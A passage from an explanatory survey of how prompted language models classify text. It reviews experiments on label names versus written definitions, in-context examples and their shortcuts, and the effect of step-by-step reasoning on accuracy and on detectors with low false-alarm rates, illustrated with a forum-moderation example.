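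The first experiment used 833 items from three public datasets, one of film reviews and two of inference. The researchers removed or replaced the class names, the definitions or both. The table shows accuracy for VON and for LAYA-TD, one of the LAYA models.

| What each option contained | LAYA-TD | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Class name and definition | 0.849 | 0.851 |
| Class name only | 0.856 | 0.510 |
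| Letter and definition | 0.797 | 0.851 |
| Letter only | 0.569 | 0.510 |
| Definition under another class's name | 0.136 | 0.851 |

Deleting every definition did not reduce LAYA-TD's accuracy. The model could use definitions, since they raised its accuracy from 0.569 to 0.797 when the options were only called A, B and so on, but it made little use of them when the options had meaningful names. When the researchers put each definition under another class's name, VON kept its accuracy, as a model that followed the definitions would, but LAYA-TD was wrong on 86% of the items.

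Relying on a label's name is harmless for film reviews, because "positive" means what people expect. It is a serious problem when a company or forum has a rule that differs from the name's everyday meaning.

### PolicyBench

Azizi and colleagues then built PolicyBench, a test in which only the definition contains the rule. A program generates support tickets from templates with six attributes. Each of the seven policies is a condition on these attributes, such as "the customer has the Enterprise plan and wants a refund". The program computes the correct answer from the attributes, which rules out labelling errors and contamination. One option is defined by the policy and the other by its negation. Half the tickets belong to each option, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

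The researchers changed only the names of the options. In the ordinary version, they called the option with the policy "escalate" and the other "hold". In the second, they called them A and B, and in the third, they swapped "escalate" and "hold". The last two rows show ordinary language models, scored by each option's full probability divided by its length.

| | Escalate and hold | A and B | Names exchanged |
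|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 0.742 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| LAYA-EN | 0.791 | 0.869 | 0.530 |
| VON | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.909 | 0.835 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.723 | 0.877 | 0.867 |

Changing the option names from "escalate" and "hold" to "A" and "B" raised LAYA-TD's accuracy by 0.151. The original names had made the model's decisions depend less on the tickets. With those names, its decision matched its decision for an empty ticket 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the letters. A perfect classifier would match about 50% of the time.

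However, LAYA-TD did better with the exchanged names than with the correct ones, so the names didn't simply override the definitions. If they had, exchanging them would have pushed accuracy far below 0.5. Azizi and colleagues suggest that "escalate" and "hold" have associations of their own, which help under some policies and hurt under others.

The models were also biased towards whichever option had the more specific definition in an early version of PolicyBench, which defined the second option as "none of the above applies". Swapping the letters A and B changed LAYA-TD's accuracy by 6.6 points in that version, but by 0.2 points once both definitions were equally detailed. The imaginary forum's prompt has a similar imbalance because it defines NO THREAT as "anything else".

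### One line of code

VON's accuracy never changed with the label names because they never reached the model. VON's code writes only each option's definition into the model's input and uses the label to report the answer. LAYA's code writes the label, a colon and the definition into the input.

Azizi and colleagues changed only this expression in both systems, without changing any weights. Without the label, LAYA-TD scored 0.891 on PolicyBench whatever the options were called. After they added the label to VON's input, its accuracy on the public datasets fell from 0.851 to 0.228 when each definition had another class's name. On PolicyBench, VON now scored 0.033 higher when the options were called by letters than when they were called "escalate" and "hold".

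The first half of this result was certain in advance, because names can't affect a model that doesn't receive them. The second half is better evidence, although VON's training probably never included labels in the input, so the altered format may itself have disrupted its answers. The language models in the table provide further support. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that renaming Jev's options changed its answers, and attributed this to the component that outputs probabilities instead of text. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B have no such component, yet names affected them about as much as they affected LAYA-TD.

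On the public datasets, however, where the class names are informative, replacing them with neutral letters lowered LAYA-TD's accuracy from 0.849 to 0.807. Neutral letters are therefore a good choice when the rule is the developer's own, but a poor one when the class name already conveys most of the definition.

The gap between word and letter labels also depended on the readout. It shrank from 12 points to 2 when Qwen2.5-7B wrote out its answer, scoring 0.930 with "escalate" and "hold" and 0.951 with letters. Exchanging the names still lowered its score to 0.793.

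### Larger models

None of the models in the PolicyBench study has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the models that most developers now prompt. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and three smaller models. They paired the definitions with the labels in every possible arrangement and concluded that models generally follow the explicit definition when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

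Their figures fit this conclusion less well than they first appear to. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. On e-SNLI, an inference dataset with three labels, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and an average of 0.74 with misplaced ones. They treat this drop as worse performance, which suggests that they scored answers against the original labels. Three definitions can be misplaced in five ways. If the labels were equally common, a model that followed the misplaced definitions perfectly would score 0 on the three arrangements that swap two definitions and −0.5 on the two that move all three, for an average of −0.2. If they did score answers this way, GPT-4's 0.74 means that it usually kept the ordinary meaning of "entailment" and "contradiction".

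Mohammadi and colleagues also report that models often fall back on prior knowledge, especially in general tasks. Similarly, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) found that models given reassigned definitions used a label's original meaning more often than the new one.

Correct definitions don't always help either. In the 2025 study, expert definitions lowered all four models' scores on e-SNLI, from 0.86 to 0.80 for GPT-4 and from 0.57 to 0.32 for Mistral-7B. On a hate speech dataset they raised all four scores, though GPT-4 gained only 0.03. This may be because the models had already learned the standard inference labels, while "hate speech" and "offensive" have no single accepted boundary.

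The best evidence on stronger models comes from a test that used meaningless category names. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) asked models to sort 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, such as whether the conclusion comes before or after the reason. The four categories were called tomil, varek, selmo and drava. Without definitions, most models scored close to 25%, the level of guessing. When the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) included definitions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100%, even with their reasoning modes turned off.

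Strong models can therefore apply a definition when the name doesn't help. Lin's test doesn't show what they do when a familiar name suggests a different answer. In Wang and Song's experiment, Hy4 argued that HateCheck's definition didn't list immigrants. This hints that it was using the definition, since the name "hate speech" alone is unlikely to have prompted that argument. A version of PolicyBench for frontier models would be a much better test, since it could show how often they still follow the name instead of the definition.

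### Where to put the definition

Developers often require a model to answer in a fixed format, set out in a schema that lists the answer's fields and can include a written description of each. A category definition can go in one of these descriptions or in the prompt, and Lin tested whether the choice matters. The table shows accuracy in percent, without reasoning modes. In the last column, the system prompt contained the correct definitions, but the schema assigned them to the wrong categories.

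| | No definitions | System prompt | Schema | Correct in prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 90 | 77 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 91 | 80 | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 53 | 54 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 84 | 83 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 did worse when the definitions were only in the schema. For the other models, the location made almost no difference as long as there was one set of definitions. (GPT-4.1's 46% without definitions is a coincidence. In a run that Lin examined, it used only two of the four labels, which happened to suit these messages.)

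Conflicting copies lowered scores more. GPT-5.5 lost 27 points, although it had scored 100% with either location alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 7%, mostly following the wrong definitions. GPT-5.4 ignored the faulty schema most completely, and it was one of the two models that had made less use of a correct one. A developer who updates a policy in the prompt but forgets an old copy in the schema could cause a similar failure, although real copies would rarely disagree as completely as Lin's.

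With 48 messages, each counts for 2.1 points, so GPT-4.1's 13-point gap between prompt and schema is a difference of six messages. Lin ran every condition five times on the same messages, so the repeats don't show how the models would do on other messages. The large losses from conflicting definitions are more reliable than the smaller differences between locations.

### Dictionary definitions and a dataset's own usage

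A definition can match a label's ordinary meaning and still not describe how the human labellers used it. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. It has 16 categories, such as letter, budget and presentation, but its creators never published definitions. "Budget" included cheques and requests for political donations, and "presentation" included press releases.

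The researchers wrote three prompts. One listed only the category names, one added dictionary definitions, and one added definitions based on how the dataset used each category. Four language models then classified the text of 38,377 pages from the dataset and 1,001 pages of the same types from other sources. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Dataset: names only | Dataset: dictionary | Dataset: own usage | Other sources: names only | Other sources: dictionary | Other sources: dataset's usage |
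|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 67.8 | 73.8 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 88.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6 | 64.8 | 70.6 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 76.4 |

Dictionary definitions did not measurably help any of the models. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b had already learned what a budget is, and their accuracy changed by 0.2 points. Definitions based on how the dataset uses the terms raised it by about 6 points. The dictionary definitions were similarly long and specific, so the gain must have come from the content of the dataset-based definitions. Wrong labels don't explain the gain, because Maverick still gained 6.9 points after the researchers removed pages with wrong or doubtful labels.

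The dataset's definitions did not clearly help any model on pages from other sources, and they lowered Qwen 3 32B's score by 3.8 points. A prompt can therefore fit one dataset too closely, much as a trained classifier can. It can also depend on labels indirectly. The models saw no labelled examples, but Larson and Leach wrote the prompt after reading 1,000 labelled documents from each of the 16 categories to work out what each category contained.

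### Sensitivity to wording

Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. On pages from other sources, Mistral 7B scored 9.9 points lower with dictionary definitions than with names alone. That drop was larger than the gap between Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B when both had only names. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) found that accuracy varied by 17% depending on which definition its models received.

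Formatting and position also affected scores in Lin's test. Without its reasoning mode, GPT-5.4 scored 91% with definitions as ordinary text in the system prompt, 79% with them in a JSON block in the system prompt, and 68% with them in the user's message. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all three cases. Stronger models may be less sensitive to format, but the test was too easy for GPT-5.5 to detect small differences.

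Some instructions have little effect. Larson and Leach added a "none of the above" option to their prompts and tested it on 2,909 documents that belonged to none of the 16 categories. Maverick, the most accurate of the four models on ordinary pages, rejected only 3% of them when the prompt listed just the category names and 8% when it used dictionary definitions. gpt-oss-20b rejected 37% with names alone and 52% with the dataset's own definitions. The prompt also included an instruction not to choose this option merely because of uncertainty, which may have made the models use it too rarely.

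Small models can miss even a negation in the question. Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, which reverses the correct answer, and LAYA-TD's accuracy fell from 0.642 to 0.358. The two figures add up to 1, as they would if the model had answered the original question. An explicit instruction to attend to the negation made no difference. VON's protection against misleading names didn't prevent the same failure. Developers using such a model should ask whether a request is unauthorised, not whether it is false that the request is authorised.

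A model's confidence is a poor indicator of these problems. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, mean confidence was 87.0% without a definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with one, whether or not the definition suited the task. For LAYA-TD, the AUROC of confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.24 when each definition had another class's name, which means that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than correct ones.

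A better check is to ask the same question twice with different option names. If the probabilities change, the names are affecting the decision. This check needs no labelled data and works on models whose code is secret. On PolicyBench, LAYA-TD gave different answers under the two sets of names for 19% of tickets. When the options were named "escalate" and "hold", it was wrong on 90% of those tickets, and its accuracy on the remaining tickets was 0.892. Telling the model to ignore the names raised accuracy by only 0.014.

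### Gaps in the policy

Even models that apply a policy carefully can disagree about what it requires. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detailed written policies for classifying real chatbot conversations. The models still disagreed in 191 instances. In more than 20 of these, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational text. In at least 15 others, the chatbot had abused the user, and the policy didn't specify whether that counted. The models also differed in how they interpreted an added instruction about how cautious to be in doubtful cases. People applying a policy with such gaps would disagree too, and the remedy is to decide the case and write the decision down.

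The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano had a different problem. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, it flagged too much. It reacted to harmful keywords and didn't apply the exceptions that followed, so it classified discussions of stereotypes as hate speech and attempts to waste scammers' time as help with crime. Adding more exceptions is therefore unlikely to help.

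## What examples in the prompt change

The forum's moderators could give a prompted model their unwritten rule about laughing emojis by stating it in the definition or by including demonstrations. Demonstrations are often easier to supply, because the moderators already have labelled messages and may struggle to put their habits into words. However, the effect of demonstrations on the model is harder to predict.

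### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two effects of demonstrations. In task recognition, demonstrations show the model which familiar task the developer has in mind. In task learning, they teach the model a new mapping from texts to labels. The emoji rule requires task learning because the pretraining text doesn't describe this forum's customs.

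A model that only recognises the task makes no use of how the prompt pairs texts with labels:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the new text, and each demonstration pairs a text xᵢ with a label yᵢ. The right-hand side has the same texts and labels, but not how they are paired. Given several film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", such a model would classify a new review using what it learned about sentiment in training, even if every label in the prompt were wrong.

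The researchers compared three kinds of prompt on 16 datasets. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, so the pairs contained no information and only task recognition could help. The third had no instructions and used numbers as labels, so the model had to learn from the pairs what each number meant. The researchers reassigned the numbers for every prompt because models associate "0" with "negative".

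With random labels, accuracy was above chance but hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about 10 percentage points after eight demonstrations. With numbers as labels, large models kept improving as demonstrations were added, while small ones gained little. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with correct ordinary labels. These results helped explain why *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) had found that wrong labels did little harm, since most of its experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights.

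Pan and colleagues acknowledge that learning to use numbers as labels may be an advanced form of recognition. A model that sees positive reviews marked 1 and negative ones marked 0 could recognise the task as sentiment classification and then only need to learn which number stands for which sentiment. Learning what a particular forum treats as a threat rather than a joke is harder, and the experiment didn't test anything like it.

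Later work found the same two effects inside newer models. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied attention heads, the components of a language model that bring information from earlier words to the current position. Each head changes the scores of the possible next words. A head that adds 2.0 to both "positive" and "negative" makes the model more likely to answer with one of these labels than with another word. A head that adds 0.5 to "positive" and subtracts 0.5 from "negative" helps the model choose between them. The researchers found that largely separate heads do these two jobs in Llama, Qwen and Yi models.

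Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. After the final "Label:" in a prompt, they copy the labels that followed earlier ones. In Llama 3 8B, the strongest tenth of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for task recognition, but only around the middle for task learning. Copying therefore mainly shows the model which labels are available.

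A harder test of task learning is to reverse the labels, so that the demonstrations contradict what the model already knows. The results conflict:

- In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), demonstrations alone worked badly on a navigation task with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and fine-tuning worked much better.
- In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed reversed sentiment labels about 52% of the time. With two labels, that is close to guessing, so the demonstrations disrupted the old mapping without establishing the new one.
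- In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model learned reversed labels to some extent, including some with only about a billion weights.

Correct labels do matter for newer models of modest size. *Learn to Select* (2025) found that reversing the labels or replacing them with arbitrary symbols could substantially change Qwen2.5-7B's performance.

### A category that instructions alone missed

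Demonstrations can make a large difference when a model doesn't apply a category at all. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested whether models could recognise Turkish light verb constructions, in which the noun supplies most of the meaning and the verb loses much of its own. Turkish uses the same verb in "Ali gave Ayşe inspiration", which means that he inspired her, and "Ali gave Ayşe a pen", where the verb has its literal meaning.

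The researchers wrote 147 sentences. A third contained a light verb construction, a third used the same verbs literally, and the rest were unrelated. The models had to answer 1 for a light verb construction and 0 for anything else, so the label names did not indicate the category. The smaller set of examples had one idiomatic and one literal sentence for each verb pattern. The table also includes BERTurk, a Turkish encoder that the researchers fine-tuned.

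| | Constructions found (of 49) | False alarms (of 98) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions only | 3 | 3 | 0.52 |
| with the smaller set of examples | 41 | 18 | 0.83 |
| with the larger set | 42 | 16 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructions only | 6 | 11 | 0.51 |
| with the smaller set of examples | 24 | 2 | 0.73 |
| with the larger set | 35 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 0 | 3 | 0.48 |
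| with the smaller set of examples | 43 | 61 | 0.63 |
| with the larger set | 43 | 43 | 0.72 |
| BERTurk, fine-tuned | 39 | 10 | 0.85 |

With only instructions in the prompt, the models found almost none of the constructions. Their accuracy was 63% to 67%, no better than the 67% they would have scored by always answering 0. Adding the same examples to the prompt led Llama to flag most of the ordinary sentences, while Qwen still missed half the constructions.

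Karakaş and Şimşek suggest that the examples mainly changed how readily each model answered 1. The balanced accuracy scores are consistent with this, but also with the models learning something new from the examples, because a model that almost never answers 1 scores near 0.5 even if it can already tell the sentences apart. The study also didn't test whether a fuller written definition would have worked as well.

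The comparison with BERTurk is not quite even. BERTurk learned from tens of thousands of sentences in existing grammatical databases, some with missing labels, and the test sentences came from a new source. The examples in the models' prompts followed the same design as the test. With so few test sentences, the small differences between the best systems could also be due to chance.

### Errors that examples leave in place

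Examples help less when a model's concept of the category is already firm. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* tested nine models from 2023 to early 2025 on datasets of toxic language. Adding four random examples, two for each label, raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5%. Adding the dataset's definition instead raised it to 82.0%, and adding both raised it to 81.6%.

Adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made without them. At that rate, four examples would correct about 7 texts in every 100, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, so they would also have made nearly 6 right answers wrong. A new prompt corrected about half of the errors made with a stated confidence between 60% and 70%, but only a fifth of those made with a stated confidence above 90%.

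### An audit of political texts

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, a 2026 audit, made these three sources of guidance conflict to find out which one models follow. It used three hand-labelled political science datasets: American news reports of protests (8 categories), reports of political violence in Pakistan (12), and sentences from party manifestos (49). Each category has a written definition.

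In the first experiment, the prompts contained no demonstrations, and the researchers attached every definition to another category's label. If the definition of a march appears next to the label "rally", a model that follows the definition will label a report of a march "rally", while one that keeps the original mapping will label it "march". The table shows how Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset, in percentages averaged over ten rearrangements.

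| | Protest reports | Political violence | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the definition | 10.8 | 12.9 | 3.2 |
| Kept the original mapping | 55.8 | 20.9 | 30.3 |
| Gave another valid label | 32.4 | 65.3 | 57.9 |
| Gave no valid label | 1.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |

Random labels would have matched the reassigned definitions 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, so Mistral followed those definitions only slightly more often than chance. In a smaller test with one rearrangement, Llama 3.3 70B followed them for 24.5% of the texts about protests and violence and for none of the manifesto sentences.

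Mistral did use definitions to some extent when they agreed with the label names. Adding correct definitions to a list of labels raised its F1 on political violence from 0.449 to 0.548. The rearranged prompts are also an extreme test, because a person who saw the definition of a march under "rally" might reasonably suspect a misprint. In PolicyBench, where the option names gave little indication of the rule, models of similar size applied definitions far better.

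Fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset's labelled texts raised the share of answers that kept the original mapping, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points across all six cases. The share that followed the reassigned definition rose reliably in only one case, by 2.0 points. Scores with the correct definitions also improved, so ordinary testing would have shown only the benefit. The training of gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, rewarded the model for applying written policies in general.

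### Reasoning or copying nearby labels?

In the audit's other experiments, a program retrieved the labelled training texts most similar to each new text and put between 8 and 20 of them in the prompt as demonstrations. The researchers compared the results with a nearest-neighbour vote, which classifies without a language model by picking the most common label among the same retrieved texts. The figures are weighted F1 scores.

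| | Manifestos | Protest reports | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, definitions only | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Mistral-7B, definitions and retrieved examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, definitions only | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, definitions and retrieved examples | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

On manifestos and political violence, the vote recovered between 74% and 93% of Mistral's improvement, depending on the dataset and which part of it the researchers tested, so most of that improvement was available without a language model. For Llama, the larger model, the vote recovered only about 35% of the improvement on manifestos and 55% on political violence on the test sets in the table.

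Although its score was similar to the vote's, Mistral used the text itself rather than only copying the labels of the retrieved examples. If it had only copied, it would have matched the vote whenever all the examples had the same label, but on manifestos the vote was right in 94% of these cases and Mistral in 83%. When the two leading labels had almost equal support, Mistral was right 48% of the time and the vote 29%. Using the text therefore helped when the examples disagreed and hurt when they were unanimous.

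One of the sentences in the audit is "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." The human label was market regulation. Mistral chose economic growth, the label of the most similar example in the prompt, although the fourth of the eight examples had the correct label. A vote among the eight examples' labels would also have failed, because equality and civic-mindedness each appeared twice and every other label once.

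More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the retrieved examples but left the texts and the correct definitions unchanged. Of the reports that each model had previously given either label, Mistral switched 65% to the other label and Llama 3.3 70B switched 79%. After a similar swap on manifestos, the figures were 26% for Mistral and 9% for Llama. The larger model was therefore better at resisting misleading examples on one dataset and worse on the other.

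Definitions added little once the prompt contained similar examples. Mistral scored slightly higher without definitions, reaching 0.555 on manifestos and 0.778 on political violence. Llama's score on manifestos rose from 0.570 to 0.610.

If a forum's moderators edit a definition but retrieve examples with the old labels, the model may keep applying the old rule. When researchers swapped two definitions on the violence dataset, Mistral scored 0.370 under the swapped definitions with the old examples and 0.739 after they relabelled the examples to match.

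The results may not carry over to current models. The Mistral-7B version dates from 2023 and Llama 3.3 from 2024. The researchers ran compressed versions of both and limited answers to 30 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. In Lin's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 applied definitions of meaningless category names perfectly, but those tests included no misleading demonstrations.

### Examples from the wrong source

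Adding labelled examples to the prompt makes a model depend on where those examples come from, as a trained classifier does. In the audit, the retrieved examples often came from the same manifesto as the sentence to classify. When the researchers excluded those examples, Mistral's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483. Mistral lost nearly half of its improvement, and Llama lost slightly more than half.

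Retrieval can also miss rare categories. On protest reports, adding retrieved examples lowered Llama's macro F1 from 0.480 to 0.411. Only 12% of the reports in one rare category, "demonstration" (a public protest), had an example from that category among those retrieved.

Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025), in *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, tested demonstrations from a different source than the texts being classified. Those texts came from another domain, used another dialect, or were deliberately difficult. Accuracy was significantly lower than with demonstrations from the same source as the texts, and it fell further as the researchers added more mismatched demonstrations. One plausible explanation is that a few examples are enough for the model to recognise the task, and any more mostly teach it the vocabulary and habits of the wrong source.

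They then replaced the demonstrations with a written description of the new texts. For a gaming forum, such a description might state that the messages come from players and that "kill" usually refers to the game. Across six families of open models, these prompts performed as well as demonstrations from the right source. This helps moderators who have no labelled messages from the new forum but know what people discuss there.

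*Gen-Z* (2023) reported a similar finding earlier, after testing models with up to 13 billion weights on 19 tasks. Adding details such as a text's source, subject and author to the label descriptions made zero-shot classification about as accurate as classification with carefully tuned demonstrations, and more stable.

The input texts in a prompt's examples can affect performance. When *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* replaced these texts with random sentences from an unrelated collection, performance fell by 3 to 16 percentage points in several of its set-ups. A larger analysis, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), similarly found that, with many examples, the choice of model and prompt style made little difference, but the models relied on regularities in the prompt and were therefore sensitive to distribution shift.

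### Shortcuts in a handful of examples

If every threat in a prompt contains "kill" and no harmless message does, a model could conclude equally well from the examples that threats of violence are banned or that the word "kill" is banned. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), collects evidence that models pick up such shortcuts from the examples in a prompt. The cue can be a word, a writing style, the position of a phrase, or a type of subject, such as cities appearing only in negative examples. A model may also favour whichever label appears most often.

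A short list of examples is likely to contain accidental patterns. Suppose a message has ten independent properties, such as being a question or containing an exclamation mark, and each occurs in half of all messages regardless of the label. With two threats and two harmless messages, the chance that a given property separates them perfectly is 1 in 8, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 74%. With four of each, the chance that at least one does so falls to about 7.5%. More examples don't help if the moderators' choice is biased, for instance if they pick only threats that contain "kill".

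Larger models are often more prone to these shortcuts, according to the survey. Song and colleagues connect this to Pan and colleagues' experiments. A model that is better at learning new mappings from examples will also learn misleading mappings.

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tried to train this weakness away in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained a small network with 80 million weights, rather than using a prompted language model, to classify an item after receiving labelled examples. These were mostly photographs that another network had already converted into numbers. In their main dataset, Waterbirds, water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, so a network can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird.

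Ordinary training failed. The network memorised the task and ignored the examples, and on birds with unusual backgrounds it was no more accurate with 512 examples than with two. The researchers then made two changes:

1. They shuffled the order of the numbers that represent each photograph, using a new order for every training sequence. The network could no longer memorise one fixed rule and had to use the examples.
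2. They kept the misleading link between bird and background in the examples but removed it from the photographs the network had to classify. Relying on the background now led to errors during training.

On a version of Waterbirds with an artificially strong background signal, the resulting network beat two standard training methods and a nearest-neighbour classifier at every number of examples. The changes also helped on a text dataset in which negation words often accompany contradictions.

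But the network had only learned to ignore the background. When the background became the correct answer and the bird the misleading cue, the network's accuracy fell to 54%. Training on many artificial tasks, each with its own misleading cue, produced a more general learner that could handle categories it had never seen. It also did well on the original Waterbirds photographs, but failed completely on the version with the strong background signal.

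Moderators who write a prompt can't retrain the model in this way, but they can balance the prompt's examples, for instance by including harmless messages that contain "kill" and threats that don't.

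## What step-by-step reasoning improves and where it does harm

Many language models can write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a label. Developers can ask for a trace in the prompt, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write one by default. A trace can make a complicated rule easier to apply, but it also slows the model down, often makes it overconfident, and sometimes leads it away from a correct answer.

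### Checking a rule one condition at a time

Suppose the forum adds a rule about adverts. Messages must not state a price, except messages tagged SALE, which must state one.

| | No price | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | Allowed | Breaks the rule |
| Tagged SALE | Breaks the rule | Allowed |

A feature-based classifier with a weight s for the tag, a weight p for a price and a bias b can't represent this rule. It flags a message when the total score is above 0, so the four cases require:

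- neither tag nor price: b < 0
- price only: b + p > 0
- tag only: b + s > 0
- both: b + s + p < 0

Adding the two middle lines gives 2b + s + p > 0, while adding the first and last gives 2b + s + p < 0. These can't both be true, so no weights will work, however many messages the moderators label. The problem is that the tag reverses the meaning of a price. A plain exception, such as "no prices, except in messages tagged SALE", would only need a negative weight for the tag. A developer could add a feature for the tag and a price occurring together, but would have to foresee every such combination.

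A prompted model can check the conditions one at a time. Given "SALE: old bike, twenty quid or nearest offer", it might write that the message has the tag and so needs a price, that "twenty quid" is a price, and that the message is therefore allowed. Each step is an easy judgement, and later steps can use its result because that result is already in the text.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, points out that a reasoning trace adds no information about the label, since the model writes it from the message and the prompt. The trace can only make the label easier to work out. Na therefore expects traces to help with policies that combine several conditions, but not with judgements that a model can make in one step.

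### Sarcasm, irony and news topics

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) used zero-shot prompts to compare direct answers with several kinds of reasoning on five classification datasets. The table shows macro F1 (%) for the five larger models on three of the datasets. The first figure in each cell is for direct answers and the second is for long reasoning traces.

| | News topics | Irony | Sarcasm |
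|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 → 87.7 | 85.9 → 87.8 | 75.0 → 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 → 86.3 | 71.5 → 78.2 | 53.7 → 64.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 84.8 → 87.0 | 71.6 → 80.1 | 56.4 → 68.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85.3 → 84.9 | 79.3 → 77.7 | 67.0 → 66.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 → 88.2 | 79.0 → 75.5 | 61.9 → 61.1 |

With step-by-step reasoning, three models improved more on sarcasm than on news topics, which makes sense because sarcasm depends on a contrast between what a writer says and means. The other two did slightly worse on sarcasm with reasoning, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the task.

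Smaller models varied even more. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to think step by step lowered its macro F1 on sarcasm from 62.1 to 52.2, while the same instruction raised Qwen3-8B's from 32.0 to 53.0. But Qwen3-8B's direct answers were right only 32% of the time on this two-label task, well below chance, so it was probably choosing the rarer label far too often. Moving the cut-off between the labels might have corrected much of this without any reasoning.

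More elaborate reasoning could greatly reduce performance. When GPT-4o-mini had to explore a branching tree of partial arguments, its macro F1 on news topics fell from 82.8 to 48.0. Many of the reasoning methods also used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Accuracy and F1 at the usual cut-off don't show how a classifier performs when false alarms have to be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tests performance under that constraint on two tasks. In safety detection, the model decides whether a user's request or a chatbot's response is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it decides whether an answer contains claims that a reference text doesn't support.

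The researchers tested eight prompted models, three of them reasoning models, and another three models fine-tuned for one of the tasks. They ran each model with and without reasoning, and in both cases took its confidence from the probabilities of the two labels' first tokens.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in most cases. Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, gained 11.1 percentage points, and a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned for safety gained 3.6 points. Among the prompted models, six of eight improved on safety and seven of eight on hallucinations. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on safety fell from 81.9% to 80.2%.

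The two fine-tuned models, however, raised many false alarms when they used reasoning. At the usual cut-off, the safety model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Lynx-8B caught 82.9% of unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 17.3% of the supported ones. The researchers then raised the cut-off until the false-positive rate fell to a chosen limit, and the table shows the remaining recall, in percent. They prompted QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, without fine-tuning it.

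| Highest false-positive rate allowed | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, with reasoning | 3.7 | 13.8 | 32.2 | 46.0 |
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, without | 19.8 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| Safety, prompted QwQ-32B, with reasoning | – | 8.1 | 27.3 | 40.2 |
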